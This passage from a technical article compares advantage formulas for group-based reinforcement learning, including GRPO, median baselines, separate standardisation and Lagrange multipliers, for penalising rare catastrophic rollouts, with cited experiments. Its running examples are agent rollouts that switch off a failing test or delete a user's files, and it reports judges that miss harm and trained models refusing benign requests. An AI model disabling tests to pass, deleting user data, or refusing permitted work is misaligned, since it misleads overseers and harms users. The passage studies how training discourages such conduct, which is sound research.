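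Making the prediction reward ten times smaller did not prevent the collapse, as expected, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's scale. A run that standardised over the whole batch did not collapse, but it reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% for its own baseline. Most of these results come from single runs. The code also computed each standard deviation over every step of the four episodes, up to 200 values, which raised the limit on an advantage from 1.5 to about 14. When training an agent, the actual limit can therefore differ greatly from the one calculated from the number of rollouts.

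Wang's agents faced no catastrophic penalty, but the groups that misled them resemble the groups without a catastrophe in the backup example, where rollouts differ only by a small penalty for checking. Wang also removed the division 70 steps after one run had collapsed, but success stayed at zero in all 11 later evaluations.

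## Medians, trimming and other robust statistics

One reward of −100 moves the mean of a group of eight by more than 12 points. Robust statistics, such as the median and the trimmed mean, are estimates that a few extreme values can move only a little. Using one as the baseline stops a catastrophic output from distorting the other outputs' advantages, but applying robust treatment to the catastrophic output's own advantage removes most of its penalty.

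### Where robust estimation comes from

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, estimates that gross errors, such as copying mistakes and misplaced decimal points, make up 5 to 10% of the values in a typical data set. Statisticians model this contamination by assuming that each observation comes from a distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from some arbitrary distribution H with probability ε. They aim to learn about F.

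One measure of robustness is the influence function, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If T(F) is the estimate and δₓ is a distribution that always gives the value x, then

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε, as ε → 0.

The influence function of the mean at a value x is x minus the mean, which has no limit. The median's influence function is bounded, because moving an extreme value further out does not change which values lie in the middle. The other common measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of a sample that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

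Several estimators lie between the mean and the median. A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end and averages the rest. The Huber estimator caps the size of each value's deviation from the estimate at a threshold, and chooses the estimate so that the capped deviations add up to zero. The median of means splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Minsker and Ndaoud (2020) point out in *Robust and efficient mean estimation* that the median of means needs at least half of the blocks to be free of outliers.

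The table applies these estimators to the group in which one rollout deletes the user's files (−D), one switches off the failing test (−10) and six are good (+1). The breakdown points follow the definitions in Rousseeuw's lectures, *Robust Statistics* (2019).

| Baseline | Corrupted values needed to break it | Baseline, D = 100 | Baseline, D = 1,000 | Advantage of the −10 rollout, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
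| Mean | 1 of 8 | −13 | −125.5 | +3 |
| Median of means, four pairs | 2 of 8 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −8.25 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 2 of 8 | −0.83 | −0.83 | −9.2 |
| Huber estimator, threshold 1.5 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10.5 |
| Median | 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 | −11 |

The median-of-means figure holds when the two harmful rollouts fall into different pairs. If they fell into the same pair, they would corrupt only one block, and the baseline would be 1.

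Every robust baseline gives the lesser harm a negative advantage, and none of these baselines changes when D rises from 100 to 1,000. With the median, the advantages are −101 for deleting the files, −11 for switching off the test and 0 for each good answer. Training therefore discourages both harms in proportion to their severity.

Robust estimators are usually less precise than the mean on clean data. Rousseeuw puts the median's efficiency at 64% on normally distributed data, so it needs about 1.6 times as many observations as the mean for the same precision. The Huber estimator with a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations reaches 96.5% efficiency.

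### A robust baseline and a robust penalty

Hampel warns that robust methods do not apply when the quantity itself varies widely and the aim is to estimate its expected value. His example is income, where a few very large values are real. For such data he recommends great care with the tails of the distribution.

A correctly graded −100 is real in the same sense. In the running example, catastrophes lower the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.7, while the median reward is 1 with or without them. A developer who trained the model to maximise its median reward would therefore remove the penalty for catastrophes. Using the median only as a baseline does not remove the penalty, as long as the baseline is independent of the rollout being scored.

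The distinction is clearer if the advantage has three parts:

Aᵢ = χ(rᵢ − b) / s,

where b is the baseline, s is a scale and χ is a function that may cap the difference. Replacing the mean with a median changes only b. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, use a robust b but also choose

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

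which never exceeds κ in size. They call the result bounded credit, and divide it by the root mean square of the capped values in the group.

They cap the difference because, when χ leaves it unchanged, every choice of s causes one of two problems, even with a robust baseline. If s stays bounded as one reward becomes more extreme, that rollout's advantage grows without limit. If s grows enough to keep that advantage bounded, the differences between all the other advantages shrink to zero.

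The table compares the options for a group with four good answers, three poor ones and one catastrophic one. The last row uses κ = 1, the value in their experiments, and treats the whole group as a single block when calculating the baseline.

| Rule | Good | Poor | Catastrophe, D = 100 | Catastrophe, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no division | +13 | +12 | −88 | −876 |
| Mean, group standard deviation | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
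| Median, no division | +0.5 | −0.5 | −100.5 | −1,000.5 |
| Robust baseline, bounded credit | +0.94 | −0.65 | −1.80 | −1.80 |

Bounded credit separates good answers from poor ones far better than GRPO does, but it loses information about the catastrophe's severity just as completely. In the group with two harmful rollouts, it gives −1.74 for deleting the files and −1.73 for switching off the test.

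Subtracting the median without division preserves the severity of the catastrophe, but it does not make the update smaller. In the group with six good answers, one poor one and a catastrophe, the squared advantages add up to about 10,200, compared with 8,900 when the mean is subtracted. The catastrophic rollout accounts for nearly all of the median's total, because the other seven no longer receive large advantages just because the catastrophe lowered the mean. Gradient clipping and Adam still limit how much the penalty changes the model.

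The advantages also no longer sum to zero. When most answers in a group are equally good, those answers get an advantage of zero and the harmful ones get large negative advantages. The good answers still become more likely as the harmful ones lose probability.

### When the robust scale is zero

A developer might also replace the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the rewards from their median. In a group of eight, one corrupted reward can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large, but making the MAD arbitrarily large takes four.

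The MAD fails in the other direction, by becoming too small. It is zero whenever more than half of the rewards are equal, as in the group with six good answers. Rousseeuw calls this implosion and warns about it because scale estimates often appear in a denominator. Only the small constant ε then prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the file deletion gets an advantage of about −1 million, and a single misplaced comma that lowers the reward by 0.01 gets −100.

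Suppose a group has four good answers with reward 1, four poor answers with reward 0 and a catastrophe with reward −100. The median is 0 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1, so the advantages are +1, 0 and −100, which is close to ideal. If just one of the poor answers had been good, five of the nine rewards would be equal and the MAD would be zero.

*MC-GRPO*, Kim's median-based method, uses this divisor. It samples G + 1 rollouts, an odd number so that one of them is the median, and computes

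Aᵢ = (rᵢ − median(r)) / (MAD(r) + ε).

The median rollout has an advantage of zero, so the method drops it and trains on the remaining G. All G contribute to training only when the rewards differ. In an odd group with two possible rewards, one value always has a majority, so the MAD is zero and every rollout in the majority gets an advantage of zero. Only the minority rollouts then contribute, and they all have the same very large advantage. Kim's experiments on MATH used rewards of this kind. They may have worked because Kim used a common variant of Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient.

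### Why the scored rollout should be left out

Including a rollout's reward in its own group mean only rescales the advantages by (G − 1)/G. Including it in the median does not simply rescale them, because whether the reward moves the median depends on the other rewards. The median is therefore not an independent baseline, and the average update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

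For example, the agent that can check for a backup prevents an average loss of 0.101 by checking, so checking raises the expected reward if its penalty is less than 0.101. If the agent checks in half of its rollouts, training with an ordinary median over eight rollouts and no division reinforces checking up to a penalty of about 0.139.

A median often coincides with common rewards, which shrinks the advantages for ordinary differences, while a catastrophe keeps its full distance from the median. The catastrophe therefore gets too much weight, which favours caution. A rare and very large success would be overweighted in the same way, which could encourage gambling.

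Taking the median of the other seven rewards removes the bias. The break-even cost returns to 0.101, and in the group with two harmful rollouts the advantages are still −101, −11 and 0. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that if both the baseline and the scale are computed without the scored rollout, the expected update on a prompt is the true gradient multiplied by a positive number, which is 1 if there is no division by a scale. Their trained method does not use this version, and they note that the guarantee would not hold with bounded credit.

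### Experiments with noisy rewards

Kim, Li and their colleagues designed these methods for small samples and unreliable graders. None of their experiments includes a rare, correctly graded catastrophe.

Kim tested the median at three group sizes on mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The middle column shows a control that samples one extra rollout, still uses the mean, and drops the rollout with the smallest advantage.

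| G | GRPO | Mean with an extra rollout | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

Across five combinations of model and dataset, the gain was 1.4 to 4.6 points at G = 2, 2.2 to 2.7 at G = 4 and 0.02 to 2.6 at G = 8. The control suggests extra sampling does not explain the gains, but it used three sampled rollouts, while the main G = 2 results on GSM8K list four. Training took about 7% longer at G = 4 in the runs shown.

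Kim limits the conclusion to mathematics rewards that came from automatic checks and were never negative. Kim also reports results for a finer-grained reward, which would have been a closer test of severity, but describes the numbers as placeholders in the caption, so they provide no evidence.

Li and colleagues' method, RoVR-GSPO, builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies the PPO clip to whole answers instead of single tokens. To test the reward side alone, they took 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers and shifted one reward in each group by 16 standard deviations of the overall reward distribution. Ordinary standardisation kept 3.6% of the original contrast among the other 15 answers, a robust baseline with the usual kind of divisor kept 3.5%, and bounded credit kept 52%.

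In mathematics training, RoVR-GSPO had a higher average score than GSPO in all 20 comparisons, each over three runs. Qwen3-4B gained 2.1 points on average with an automatic check and 4.0 with a learned reward model. The robust advantage alone added 1.0 of those 4.0 points, and the rest required a separate change to how the method combines token probabilities.

The full version of their baseline splits a group into blocks, finds a robust centre for each and then combines the centres. It needs at least nine rollouts, one more than a conventional group of eight, to protect against both a wholly corrupted block and an outlier inside another block. In smaller groups, the guarantee can cover only one of these problems.

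An earlier method by the same lead researchers uses a robust baseline but still uses the standard deviation. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of models that answer a question, criticise each other's answers and revise their own. Their baseline was the median of robust block centres, computed over a batch. They added noise from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so large that it has no mean.

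With this noise, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 22.5% to 32.5% on the competition set AMC23 in one pairing, but only from 56.0% to 56.6% on the larger MATH500. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 60% on AMC23 and did not change on MATH500. It fell from 16.7% to 10.0% on another competition set. The competition sets are small, so these changes are differences of only a few answers.

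The results with Cauchy noise are weak evidence about how these methods handle catastrophes. The extreme rewards carried no information about the answers, so reducing their influence could only help. Reducing the influence of an accurate −100 would weaken the most important information in the group.

### False alarms at a low base rate

The case for a robust penalty is stronger when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a judge recognises every catastrophe but also flags 1% of harmless rollouts. At q = 1/1000, 100,000 rollouts contain 100 catastrophes and 99,900 harmless rollouts, of which the judge flags 999. The share of flags that are correct is

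100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9.1%,

or about one in eleven. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be as low as the catastrophe rate itself, 0.1%.

When only one output in a group is flagged, GRPO gives it an advantage of about −2.65, whether the agent deleted the user's files or an empty temporary folder. About 8.5% of groups contain a flagged output, while 0.8% contain a catastrophic one.

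Random false alarms add variance but do not favour one kind of answer over another. But real judges tend to react to particular features. If the judge flags any command that deletes something, training teaches the agent to avoid all deletion, and the total push from false alarms is about ten times that from real catastrophes.

No statistic computed from the eight rewards can distinguish a false −100 from a true one, because they are the same number, so a robust penalty weakens both. Hampel advises treating outliers separately instead of throwing them away, which here would mean checking each flag before training on it. Only 1.1% of rollouts would need a check. If a second judge had the same error rate and made its mistakes independently, about ten in eleven of the flags both judges agreed on would be correct.

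### Harm that the judge passes

Judges do not make mistakes independently, at least when they miss harm. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 as harmless with a probability of at least 93%. Two open safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30. The first would have missed only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's.

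Jev made no confident false alarms in these tests, which is encouraging, but the tests were too small to establish the accuracy that rare harm requires. Even if all 4,324 responses had been harmless, zero false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below 0.07%, which is close to q = 0.1%.

A catastrophe that the judge fails to flag earns an ordinary reward, so neither a large D nor a robust baseline affects it. If the rollout also completes the task, it can get a positive advantage. If the judge missed 11% of catastrophes at random, the average penalty would fall by 11%, but if those misses were all the cases of one kind of harm, that kind would receive no penalty.

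Lee and colleagues also trained two chat models with Jev's verdicts as the reward, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. In one version, the reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus the probability of harm. In another, it was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On Llama-3.1-8B, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups were silent with the binary reward, compared with 70 to 75% with the probability-based reward.

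They then used a separate judge to estimate how much harm Jev was confidently passing. This amount fell in all 11 runs that used the probability as the reward, significantly in seven. It rose in both runs that used the binary reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points of all responses to harmful prompts. Both binary runs still lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, from 28.7% to about 16%, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the increase.

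Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a second judge, gpt-4o-mini, caught some harm but also raised false alarms. In a human-labelled sample, it flagged 58% of the harmless responses among those cases. Llama refused 26% and 16% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the two runs without the second judge, and 50% and 39% with it. The second judge caught none of the ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed in the labelled sample, and two stronger models caught one each.

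The measured amounts of harmful output that passed are uncertain. Among confident passes that the separate judge had marked as unsafe or controversial, people judged only 13% harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. The labelled sample came from runs with the probability reward, so no human labels confirm the rise under the binary reward.

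## Scoring harm separately from task quality

A developer can record a judge's verdict on harm separately from the score for task quality. Each rollout then has a task score R and a harm score C, which is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Training must still combine the two into one advantage, using a weight w for harm, and the result depends on the order of operations.

In the combined order, training computes a total reward S = R − wC and standardises it within the group. This is ordinary GRPO, with w in the role of the penalty D. In the separate order, training standardises each number first and adds them afterwards:

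A = Z_R − w · Z_C.

Here Z_R and Z_C are the task score and the cost, each standardised within the group.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) used the separate order with equal weights because GRPO favours whichever score varies most. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. A separate judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the model was trained with the separate order. TRL now includes the separate order as a setting, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends when rewards have very different scales.

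### How a shared standard deviation couples the weights

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what the combined order does to the weights. Let w_R be the weight on the task score, and let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the group standard deviations of R, C and S. Since R − mean(R) equals σ_R · Z_R, and likewise for the cost, the combined advantage is

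A = (w_R σ_R / σ_S) · Z_R − (w σ_C / σ_S) · Z_C.

The effective weight of each component is therefore its nominal weight times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. That divisor contains every weight:

σ_S² = w_R² σ_R² + w² σ_C² − 2 w_R w · Cov(R, C).

When w is large, σ_S is close to wσ_C, so the effective weight of harm stays near 1 as w grows, while the effective weight of the task score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w. If there are several kinds of harm, a large weight on one also shrinks the effective weights of the others.

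The derivative of the update g with respect to w gives the same result. If N_C and N_S are the undivided updates for the cost and the total, then

∂g/∂w = −N_C / σ_S + N_S · Cov(S, C) / σ_S³.

The first term is the stronger penalty for harm that the developer wants. The second comes from the change in the divisor, and the two cancel for large w. In the separate order, the derivative is −N_C / σ_C, which does not depend on any weight.

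Girgis and colleagues conclude that changing one weight in the combined order also changes the relative influence of the other components. However, within one group, σ_S divides every component equally, so it changes the length of that group's update but not its direction. The distortion arises between groups, because a group with a catastrophe loses most of its task signal while a group without one keeps all of it.

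### One group under both orders

Suppose five of eight rollouts succeed at the task and three give poor answers, and one of the successful five also deletes the user's files. The task score has a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so Z_R is +0.77 for each success and −1.29 for each poor answer. The cost has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331, so Z_C is +2.65 for the rollout that deletes the files, which is the largest value possible in a group of eight, and −0.38 for every other rollout.

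| Order | Harm weight w | Harmless success | Poor answer | Catastrophe | Gap between harmless success and poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Combined | 10 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 | 0.31 |
| Combined | 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |
| Separate | 1 | +1.15 | −0.91 | −1.87 | 2.07 |
| Separate | 10 | +4.55 | +2.49 | −25.7 | 2.07 |
| Separate | 100 | +38.6 | +36.5 | −264 | 2.07 |

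In the separate order, the gap between good and poor answers stays at 2.07. The harm term for the catastrophe is −2.65 times w, so w now determines how heavily the catastrophe is penalised. The size of the cost still has no effect, since changing C from 1 to 1,000 for a catastrophe leaves Z_C unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues present this invariance as an advantage because nobody has to tune the scales of the scores. It also means that a developer can penalise a catastrophe more heavily only by raising w.

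The group mean still shifts when harm is scored separately. Every harmless rollout gets a credit of 0.38w, so a poor but harmless answer has a positive advantage once w exceeds 3.4. As with a mean-only method, this adds noise without reversing the average direction of the update. A large w also produces huge updates again, which gradient clipping and Adam then limit.

In the running example, GRPO treats a catastrophe as if it scored about 1.2 points below the other answers. The separate order multiplies that gap by w, so setting w to about 83 restores the influence of the original penalty of 100.

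Even w = 83 can be too small, because the separate order also magnifies small differences in the task score. For the agent that loses 0.05 of its task score by checking for a backup, the average push towards skipping the check is 0.464 per group, and the average push against skipping is 0.00066w. The agent therefore learns to check only if w exceeds about 700, whereas a mean-only method would need a penalty of just over 50.

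### What the weight cannot do

Girgis and colleagues require their weights to sum to one, so no single weight can grow without limit. Severity is then expressed only through the ratio between the weights. With weights of 0.01 for the task and 0.99 for harm, the catastrophe in the group above gets −2.61, a harmless success +0.38 and a poor answer +0.36, almost the same as in ordinary GRPO. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, however, the task signal is equally weak in all the other groups, so the ratio of 99 to 1 holds across the batch. Raising the harm weight to 0.999 would strengthen the harm signal by only 1% and cut the task signal to a tenth.

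The weight on Z_C has no effect in a group without a violation, because every cost is zero and so Z_C is zero for every rollout. In the running example, 99.2% of groups contain no violation, the same share as in ordinary GRPO.

A cost of 0 or 1 also treats all violations alike, so switching off a failing test counts as much as deleting the user's files. A graded cost only partly fixes this. If deletion has a cost of 100 and switching off the test has a cost of 10, the harm term for a lone violation of either kind in a group of eight is still −2.65w. If both occur in the same group, the lesser violation's cost is below the group average, so its harm term becomes slightly positive, at +0.11w.

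Giving each kind of harm its own score and weight lets training distinguish them when they occur in different groups. If one rollout in a group of eight deletes data and another switches off the test, the deletion still adds 0.38 times its weight to the second rollout's advantage. This outweighs the penalty for switching off the test if the weight on deletion is more than seven times as large.

### Lagrange multipliers

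Instead of choosing w by trial and error, a developer can state how often harm may occur and let training adjust the weight. The problem becomes to maximise the average task score subject to a limit, or budget, d on the average cost:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The usual method replaces the limit with an adjustable price on violations, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The policy maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and after each update the algorithm compares the measured violation rate Ĉ with the budget:

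λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η is the multiplier's step size. If violations exceed the budget, λ rises and harm counts for more. If they fall below it, λ declines and the task score counts for more. Girgis and colleagues apply the same rule to the logits from which they compute their weights.

The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it responds late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes how this delay makes the violation rate and the multiplier oscillate. It damps the oscillation by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. A multiplier does not guarantee that the policy stays within the budget. *Learning When to Act* (2026) set a 1% budget on simulated control tasks, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The final policies violated the constraint 43% of the time on a pendulum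 task and 59% on a quadrotor task, and the pendulum results varied widely between runs.

The order of operations determines whether raising the multiplier affects the policy. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to refuse harmful requests, with a 10% budget for harmful replies. The reward on those requests was 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability of harm, so standardising it cancels the factor 1 + λ. When reward and penalty were combined before standardising, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of replies to test attacks were harmful, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without a budget. Standardising them separately reduced this to 4.8%, and a mean-only method reduced it to 6.1%. Each figure is an average over three runs.

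### Budgets below one event per batch

A catastrophe budget would be far lower than 10%. Suppose the developer allows one catastrophe in 100,000 rollouts, the true rate is one in 1,000, and each batch has 1,024 rollouts. The budget then allows about 0.01 catastrophes per batch, but the measured rate can only be zero or a multiple of 1/1,024.

With η = 0.5, the step size Han used, a batch with one catastrophe raises λ by about 0.0005, and a batch with none lowers it by 0.000005. On average, λ rises by about 0.0005 per update. It would take roughly 168,000 updates to reach a weight of 83, and longer if catastrophes became rarer during training.

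Even with a much larger step size, λ would act more as a count of catastrophes than as a control on them. Because d is so small, λ is approximately η/1,024 times the number of catastrophes sampled since training began. One catastrophe raises λ as much as 97 batches without one lower it. A higher λ also has no effect until another catastrophe appears, because Z_C is zero in every group without one.

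Setting the budget to zero eliminates the decline. *AutoCost* (2023) points out that a policy that meets a zero limit on average must be safe in every state it reaches, because costs cannot be negative and so cannot offset one another. No finite sample can confirm that a policy meets this limit. Even with a budget of one in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 consecutive rollouts without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is within budget.

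An average can also hide a dangerous prompt. If one prompt in a hundred has a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have none, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, which meets the budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to using a single multiplier, and trains a network that gives each state its own. The oscillations get worse because the network generalises from one state to another.

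Errors in the judge matter more at low budgets. Han proves that if the judge's average score exceeds the true violation rate by b, and the multiplier settles between zero and its upper limit, the true rate ends up at d − b, where d is the budget. For the earlier judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless rollouts, b is about 0.01, so no policy could meet a budget of one in 100,000. The multiplier would rise to its limit and keep penalising whatever the judge flags. A judge that misses harm can let the true rate exceed the budget, and can even switch the constraint off.

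Han produced both failures by distorting a judge's probabilities without changing their order. Inflating the probabilities drove the multipliers to their limit in all three runs, while deflating them drove the multipliers to zero and left harm no lower than without a budget. Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled responses solved the problem in these experiments. That many labels is enough for a 10% budget, but if catastrophes occur once in 1,000 responses, the sample would probably include none.

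### The gridworld experiment

Girgis and colleagues tested their method, Constrained GRPO, in three settings. In the simplest, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a goal, avoiding lava on 20% of the squares and recharging its battery before it falls below 10%. The budget for each kind of violation was 1%. Training used groups of eight, with 64 episodes per update and 512,000 episodes in total.

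In the separate order, the violation rates rose towards the 1% limits and training was steadier across five runs. The combined order pushed both rates close to zero early and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small, and its final policies reached the goal less reliably.

The combined order was therefore safer here. When every rollout in a group reaches the goal, the task score does not vary, so standardising magnifies even a tiny penalty for touching lava. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely. But this amplification requires at least one rollout in the group to touch lava, so it offers little protection against rare harm.

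### Driving on NAVSIM-v2

The largest experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. Its overall score multiplies several safety checks by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures, so a single failed check makes a scene's score zero. Girgis and colleagues started from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images, trained it on driving examples, and then ran reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per scene on about 11,000 scenes. They required the model to meet each of three constraints in 99% of cases: avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area, and keep to the correct direction of travel.

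The table shows results on difficult test scenes. Real scenes come from recorded drives, while synthetic ones start the car in a poor position it has to correct. PPO-Lagrangian combines a multiplier with PPO and its value model.

| Method | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes | No at-fault collision, real scenes | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
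| Starting model | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as the reward | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, separate order, tuned fixed weights | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined order | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate order | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Using the overall score as the reward made the model worse than it was before training. Any violation reduces this all-or-nothing reward to zero, so a rollout that fails one check gets no more credit than one that fails them all. A group in which every rollout fails a check therefore provides no learning signal.

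Constrained GRPO in the separate order had the best overall score on real scenes and beat the combined order on both sets. In the combined order, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the target. Meanwhile, the car's progress kept improving even though the weight on progress was close to zero. In the separate order, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and the weight later moved to collisions when they became more frequent.

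PPO-Lagrangian did better than Constrained GRPO on synthetic scenes and caused fewer collisions on both synthetic and real scenes. On real scenes, it had an at-fault collision in 1.4% of cases, compared with 4.3% for Constrained GRPO. On these results, PPO-Lagrangian would be the better choice for a developer who cares most about the worst outcome, even though it requires a second network.

The starting model left the drivable area in about 21% of real scenes. At that rate, nearly 98% of groups of 16 would contain a violation, compared with 1.6% at a rate of one in 1,000. The results show that separate standardisation helps a multiplier enforce a limit when most groups contain a violation. However, a Lagrangian version of GRPO failed to reduce rarer harm in an experiment discussed below.

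### Mathematics with a limit on errors

On GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main objective and treated correctness, format and giving a whole number as constraints. They required 75% of answers to be correct for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. The table gives the share of correct answers on the test set. GDPO also uses the separate order, with fixed weights.

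| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined order | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate order | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

The separate order clearly beat the combined one at every size, but PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate with the largest model. All the models reached their required accuracy on the training problems, but none did on the test set. A budget that holds during training can therefore fail on new prompts, even when violations are frequent enough to measure easily.

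### GDPO and other ways to combine scores

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately because GRPO often gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. In a group of two answers with unequal total rewards, GRPO always produces the same two advantages, however large the difference. If there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, standardising them separately makes the gap between the answers' advantages twice as large when one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither as when they differ on only one. On competition mathematics with a length limit, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points over GRPO.

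GDPO then standardises the summed advantages over the whole batch, which brings back a shared divisor. Suppose the group from the worked example is one of 128 and is the only one with a catastrophe. With w = 100, this final step changes the catastrophe's advantage from −264 to about −30 and shrinks the gap between good and poor answers to about a ninth of its size throughout the batch. With w = 1,000, the catastrophe's advantage is still about −30, but the gap shrinks to about a ninetieth. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without this step.

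They also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model tends to maximise the easier one whatever the weights, so the weights may not produce the intended priorities. They therefore give the easier reward only if the harder one passes a threshold. Applied to harm, this would mean giving no task reward to a rollout that causes a catastrophe. Task success could then not offset harm, but catastrophes would not appear more often in training.

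Separate standardisation has not always helped. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a baseline that combined the rewards, and attributes this to dilution of the correctness signal. Two of the four runs crashed or ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method. Still, a harm signal could be diluted in the same way if it shared influence with several minor scores.

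*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the combined reward but replaces its variance in the divisor with the sum of the correlations between its components. Correlations do not depend on scale, so the advantage still reflects severity. In the worked group, the catastrophic output would get an advantage of about −73 at w = 100 and −735 at w = 1,000. The method had the highest average score on coding tests at all four model sizes, with 51.5% at the largest size against 48.9% for GDPO. When the penalty is large, it behaves much like a mean-only method and is similarly noisy.

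Another option is to add the penalty after standardising the task score, without centring it. In the worked group with a penalty of 100, the catastrophe would get an advantage of about −99 and the other seven rollouts would keep their ordinary advantages. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, include a penalty of this kind when training a hybrid-vehicle controller that must end each trip with the right battery charge. The controller met this requirement 75.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier on their penalty shrinks by a fixed percentage after every batch without a violation, so if catastrophes were rare, the penalty would fade between them.

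### SafeDojo and a clinical agent

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the separate order and a multiplier to robot arms. It trains the policy inside a learned video simulator so that training doesn't risk real collisions. One network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a budget of 0.2.

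On a simulated benchmark, the robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% under the best earlier method. When the obstacles were in new positions, the lead almost disappeared (49.62% versus 49.50%). The multiplier's starting value strongly affected the results because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, the safe success rate was 58% with a starting value of 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

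Because the cost is a predicted probability, rollouts can differ in risk even when none of them causes a collision. A group without a violation can therefore provide a harm signal, which it never could if the cost were only 0 or 1. The signal depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and standardising magnifies small prediction errors. The developers trained their predictor on 750 collisions and 750 safe trajectories for each set of tasks. When catastrophes are rare, that many examples of failure are seldom available.

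In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Constrained GRPO to train a language-model agent to act as a general practitioner. The agent had to decide whether to treat a patient or refer the case to a specialist, and missed referrals counted as safety violations. It did better than agents trained without constraints, but its rate of safety failures was still far above a clinically acceptable level. About 41% of the test cases required a referral, so opportunities for this kind of harm were common.

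## Average reward against protection from the worst cases

Missed catastrophes, a shifted group mean and a cancelled penalty all make training optimize the average reward poorly. To correct these errors, a developer needs more rollouts or a better formula for the advantage. But if average reward is the wrong objective, better estimates only make training reach the wrong policy more reliably.

### How the mean can favour a gamble

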